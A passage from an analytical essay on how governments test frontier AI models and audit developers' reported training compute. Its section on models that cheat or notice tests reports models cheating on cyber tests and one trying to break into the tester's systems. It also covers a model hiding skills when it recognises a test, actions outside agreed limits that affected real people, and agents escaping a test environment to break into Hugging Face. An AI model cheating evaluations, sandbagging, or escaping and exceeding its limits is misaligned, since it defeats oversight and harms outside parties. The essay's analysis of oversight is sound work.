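A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The method can then place two models that took different tests on the same scale, if the tests share some questions or some other models took both. This could make scores from different benchmark versions easier to compare. But exam boards have thousands of candidates, while CAISI has few models, many of them closely related. Costa cites simulations in which the method gave unstable rankings with samples like that.

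An agency can test open-weight models without the developer's help, including models from foreign developers that would ignore a questionnaire. AISI has used such tests to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It found a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and a smaller one in its next results. A government can buy access to closed models like any other customer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

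### Models that cheat or notice the test

A model can inflate its test score by cheating, for example by finding the answer in the testing system instead of solving the task. In 2026 AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and every frontier model it examined had tried it, according to The Decoder. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases.

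A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The ability to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has become more common in recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

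Recognising tests could greatly lower a model's measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs but always behaves well when it recognises the test. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 6% of the others. If it recognises nine-tenths of them, it misbehaves in 30% of the others. The published figure would be 3% in both cases, as it would be for a model that misbehaves 3% of the time whether or not it is being tested.

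A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of conduct and tests of skill differently. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could fail on purpose, so a low score may mean that it lacks the skill or that it is hiding it. A high score is harder to fake, because if cheating has been ruled out, a model that broke into a network can break into that network, whatever it believed about the exercise. The Zero Energy successes are therefore much firmer evidence than a failure on the same test would have been.

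Developers and governments already disagree about how to interpret such results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the agreed limits that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

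The same doubt applies to the results of a test OpenAI built to check whether a model exceeds its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but a model that recognised every test might also score zero.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to deal with this. With such access, a tester can look for signs of awareness that never appear in the model's written reasoning, and can suppress the awareness to see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the argument is sound, since a tester who sees only answers can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it is aware of being tested. The need may grow, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to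 monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

### The American framework

Since June 2026, US officials have had access to leading AI models under an arrangement that the government calls voluntary. An executive order that month called for a framework giving the government access up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner, in an October analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

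In late July the government was reportedly close to a final version of its review framework. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

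Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and developers could train their models on published tests. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of models tested, the types of test or the rules for deciding which companies take part. The US government may now know more about the capabilities of unreleased models than anyone outside the companies, but it publishes no series comparable to AISI's trends report.

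Thirty days is enough time for an agency to run an existing test but not to develop a new one. Even at GPT-6 Astra's slower pace, the agency could fit in about 16 Zero Energy runs one after another, and many more in parallel, but AISI took five months to build the network. The government therefore needs its tests ready before a model arrives, and a test it wrote for the previous generation may already be too easy.

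### Compelled answers or compelled access

A legal duty to report capabilities costs little to administer and can cover models that a developer uses only internally. The developer's staff also know best how to get good performance out of its models. But they report only the tests the developer ran, under conditions it chose, and an official who doubts a score has nothing to compare it with.

With a legal right to test, one agency could run every developer's models on the same tasks, with the same budget and grader. Running the tests costs little. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 Zero Energy runs come to about $2,000. Skilled staff are scarce, however, and even they make mistakes, as the faulty router and the impossible task show. The European Commission already has the power to obtain access for testing, but it must still build or borrow the tests.

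Testing with access alone can also produce figures that are too low. ARC Prize had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded a fifth of the score that OpenAI later obtained. A developer that wanted a model to pass a safety review would have little reason to tell officials about settings that made it look more dangerous. If the review can delay a release, as the American one apparently can, the developer has even more reason to withhold information than one near a compute threshold.

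The two powers therefore work better together. Developers could report their scores with the complete settings, and the agency could rerun a sample. This would be like a record check, except that the agency would compare the developer's answer with a new measurement instead of an existing record. If a developer claimed a 90% success rate, for example, the agency could repeat 20 randomly chosen tasks and reject the claim if the model failed five or more. A model that really succeeded 90% of the time would fail this check about 4% of the time. A model with a true rate of 60% would fail it 95% of the time, but one with a true rate of 80% would fail it only 37% of the time. The agency would therefore need a larger sample wherever a ten-point difference could change a decision.

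For dangerous skills, the agency would also have to check whether the developer's scores are too low. It would need to try to beat them, using more tokens, better tools or access to the model's internal workings, and publish how hard it had tried. Repeating the developer's test would not expose a weak setup, because the agency would get the same low score.

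## Audits of a reported compute figure

An agency that doubts a test score can run the test again, but a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is too expensive to repeat just to check its compute figure. The agency has to check the figure against records of the run, such as logs, invoices and electricity readings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the UK in April and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

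Legal powers alone are not enough to audit a reported compute figure. The Commerce Department could have inspected records under section 705, and the European Commission can now demand information, but officials with these powers still need a way to calculate the number of operations from the records.

### A plausibility check

Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 100 days. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the most the chips could have done is:

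100,000 × 10^15 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP

The reported figure is 58% of that maximum. That is above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical, so an auditor should query it.

The developer may be able to explain the high utilisation. If the run used 8-bit numbers, the peak doubles, utilisation falls to 29% and the reported figure is plausible. The chips may instead have repeated some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a developer declares 10^25 FLOP but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 for this reason. If the audited developer included repeats in the same proportion, its total without them is 3.3 × 10^26 and its utilisation is 39%. This would explain the high utilisation, but the developer would have reported the wrong quantity to the European Commission, which excludes repeats. If the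 5 × 10^26 already excluded repeats, the same proportion implies that the chips performed 7.5 × 10^26 operations, or 87% of their maximum, and the auditor should ask for further explanation.

A figure that passes this check could still be far from the true total. If utilisation can be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the same chips running for the same number of days could produce a total anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 4.3 × 10^26.

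### Comparing the figure with the electricity meter

If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other overheads, the run should use:

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,400 hours = 336 million kWh, or 336 GWh

The auditor can compare this estimate with the site's meter, which the utility reads for its own bills. The assumed 1.4 kW per chip is probably slightly high. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply 1.26 kW per chip, which would give 302 GWh. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes data centres with over a million chips as needing more than 1 GW, or very roughly 1 kW per chip. A reading of 310 GWh would therefore be no reason to doubt the reported figure.

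A reading of 200 GWh should raise doubts about a report of 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. That much electricity could power only 60,000 to 66,000 chips for that long, and they would have to run at 88% to 97% of their peak to perform that many operations. Either the chips used 8-bit numbers or something in the report is wrong.

An auditor can use electricity meter readings to check the reported number of chips and days of training, but the readings are a poor check on the number of operations. They are most useful at a site that only trains the model, since otherwise the auditor has to work out how much of the electricity went to other jobs.

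A power meter that takes frequent readings could also help confirm the dates of a training run. Ansari considers facility power metering ready for coarse detection of AI training but found no published false-positive rates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since provided some from simulations. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, its method detected at least 96% of training runs by operators who were not hiding anything, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An ordinary electricity bill is far less detailed, so the auditor would need to install a meter before the run began. The method has not yet been shown to work at real sites.

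### Working through the records

Billing records are the easiest source to obtain. According to Ansari, cloud providers already record the chip-hours and types of chip each customer uses, for billing. For the run above, the invoices should add up to 240 million chip-hours. But each provider has only its own records, and there are no such invoices for chips that a developer owns. For those chips, the auditor would need purchase records and the scheduling log.

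Some logs omit information that an auditor needs. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 chip-hours for the year to date. It warns that the cluster's log records that a job used a graphics chip but not which model, so the university can only estimate what the same computing would have cost to rent. Estimating FLOP from the log would be even harder, because chips differ so much in speed.

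Once the chip-hours are settled, the auditor can estimate utilisation by sampling. It could choose short stretches of the run at random and use the training records to see how many tokens the chips processed per second. It could also have the developer repeat a few stretches on the same type of chip. If utilisation averages 35% and typically varies by 10 percentage points between stretches, a sample of 25 stretches would give the average to within about 4 points, which is an error of about 11% in total compute. A sample of 100 would halve that error. Both are well within the 30% that the European Commission allows. The auditor would have to sample pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, because utilisation differs so much between them.

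All this tests one reported run. To find out whether a developer has reported everything, the auditor has to add up all the uses of its chips and compare the sum with what the chips could have done, which researchers call compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as medium and expects it to take less than a year to get ready. Here is an invented company with 300,000 chips, over the same 100 days:

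| Use | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Reported training run | 10 |
| Serving customers | 12 |
| Experiments | 5 |
| Idle | 2 |
| Unexplained | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The auditor had accounted for 97% of the company's chips, but at 35% utilisation the unexplained million chip-days could still have supplied 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could therefore rule out a second run of 10^26 FLOP, but not one above the European threshold.

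### The Dean and Larsen proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing a whole company's compute. It was published through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. The plan is intended to make it possible to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the auditing system could serve other purposes.

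Each company would log every workload in chip-hours, along with the type of chip, the time and who started it. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data used and any further jobs they launched. The company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads into categories. It would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify the shares. In one hypothetical disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

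The published report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. I would like to see such a list in any official survey, since most statistical agencies settle these discrepancies in private.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to report whatever let them carry on. They argue that additional measures would let auditors keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They reached this estimate by reasoning, without audited disclosures to compare with a known allocation, so the true error could be much larger. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

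Whether 6% is good enough depends on the use. If it means 6% of a company's compute, it would be a great improvement on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, whose 90% range is far wider. But for the invented company above, 6% is 1.8 million chip-days, enough for a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The basic version might be adequate for a confidential statistical survey, where a company has much less to gain from a wrong answer.

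The disclosures would show how compute is split between research and serving customers, which outsiders can't see. They would not provide a verified FLOP figure for any one model, because the common unit adjusts for differences between chips but not for utilisation. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the categories are hard to define, so two careful auditors could agree on the number of chip-hours but disagree on how many went into making models more capable.

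In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor must check that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that there is no other compute. In survey terms, the first check looks for measurement error and the second for coverage error. The second is harder for a company's own auditor, who starts from the company's list of its sites. Chip-sales records and satellite estimates would help most with that check.

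### Software and hardware that keep their own records

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, lists four ways to verify what developers say: audits by people, software that keeps records which are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. The board thinks outsiders could verify several things now or soon, including the amount of compute and how much of it goes to training or to serving users. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

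The brief also describes a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government before a large run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. This would build an independent record check into the reporting, as long as the provider and developer were separate companies, unlike Google and Google DeepMind.

In principle, chips that count their own operations could remove the need to estimate utilisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue "receipts" for their work, which a developer could add up to prove how much compute it had used without revealing what the work was. According to Ansari, H100s already contain counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging. Ansari estimates that purpose-built metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years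 to deploy widely, so wide use is at least five years away. In the UN brief, experts' estimates for using such hardware between rival states vary even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

For the next few years, then, verification will mostly mean people reading records.

### What financial auditing offers

Financial auditors reviewing a company's accounts decide how large an error would matter, examine the biggest items, sample the rest and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A compute audit could work the same way, since a few large runs usually make up much of what a threshold is meant to catch.

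In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should see confidential material, including training processes and records of how a company allocates its compute. They define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The first matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out deception large enough to matter, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An official who receives an "audited" compute figure would need to know which level the auditor had reached.

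Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. This would address cases where a developer keeps using an old measurement of its utilisation. The auditor could certify the measurement for pre-training on a particular type of chip, and the certificate would lapse when the developer moved most of its work to reinforcement learning.

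A well-known weakness of financial auditing is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a supervisory board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a growing market for audits, but these safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

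Auditing also depends on accounting rules. Without agreed rules, an auditor could truthfully certify any of the three totals that different counting rules gave for the invented model. Casper and colleagues propose principles for such rules and leave the thresholds to others, which seems the right order. American research spending shows the risk, since many large companies gave two figures that did not match even though auditors check the underlying accounts.

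### Does auditing matter more than compulsion?

There is a reasonable case that it does. Some of the compulsory pollution reports still seem to have been inaccurate, while Engineering Group volunteered figures that outsiders could check against one another.

But a missing developer can distort a national total more than a wrong answer does. In the earlier example of ten developers, a voluntary survey with perfect audits would still be 40% too low if the largest declined. A compulsory survey with no audits would be 30% too low if all ten replied and each understated its compute by 30%. The compulsory survey would be more accurate unless that shared error exceeded 40%. Auditing only the largest developer's answer would cut the compulsory survey's shortfall from 30% to 18%.

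The case for auditing is stronger when a threshold applies to a single model, because the regulator already has the developer's figure and needs to know whether it is right.

The stronger objection to relying on voluntary audits is that the developer sets the terms. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

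The same investigation shows that voluntary access can be useful. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) call METR's resulting report remarkably thorough, and the team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But OpenAI had a public incident to explain. A developer with an unremarkable compute figure has no such reason to give auditors access, and if it did give them access, it could agree to questions about pre-training and decline those about reinforcement learning.

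I think it is mostly true that voluntary audits will happen where they suit the developer, and that a dependable series of figures needs a legal right to see the records. Financial auditing supports this view, since the law requires it of listed companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from another field, the American register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, where inspections confirm what the organisations disclose. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, though these may not cover compute.

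The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. It says auditors with the access of a privileged employee would still be preferable. That seems wise for checking a reported compute figure, since few employees know a project's total compute.

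### What audits would cost

METR's investigation is a rare case with a reported cost. Hall and Thompson report that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage alone, because there was far too much text for three people to read. The team then had to worry whether the AI had summarised it correctly.

Checking a compute figure should need much less of this, since most of the work is adding up chip-hours and comparing them with invoices. Sorting thousands of research jobs by purpose, as Dean and Larsen propose, would be closer to METR's task and would raise the same doubts about AI reviewers. Even so, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run of 240 million chip-hours would cost $480 million, and $400,000 is less than 0.1% of that. Staff would add to the cost, and the shortage of people who understand both training clusters and auditing may limit audits more than money does.

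Cost estimates for broader schemes are guesswork. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, guesses that a plan to register and inspect chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would raise chip prices by "a few percent". It also says that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. If so, a 3% increase would be offset in about a month.

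### What auditors would see

Developers mainly object that an auditor would learn their secrets. Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and personal data as the reasons companies resist giving access. A scheduling log could reveal which research ideas a developer was pursuing, and an auditor that worked for several developers would know the plans of all of them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. For a compute figure, the public report could be as short as a statement from the auditor that the number the developer gave the government was accurate to within 10%, without the number itself.

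Technical checks are more thorough but less mature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a shared computing environment that would examine the records and release only a disclosure in a pre-agreed format. Neither side would have to trust the other's computers. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May 2026, but no regulator yet uses a system like this to check a compute report.

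Developers might also be able to offer auditors a substitute for the most sensitive access. Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated audits of AI models. When the task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. When the task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer, access to the model's internals was decisive. Their experiments did not involve compute records, but checking a compute figure seems closer to the second task. An auditor would need the chip-hours, the type of chip and some direct evidence of utilisation, but could do without the model's parameters and training text.
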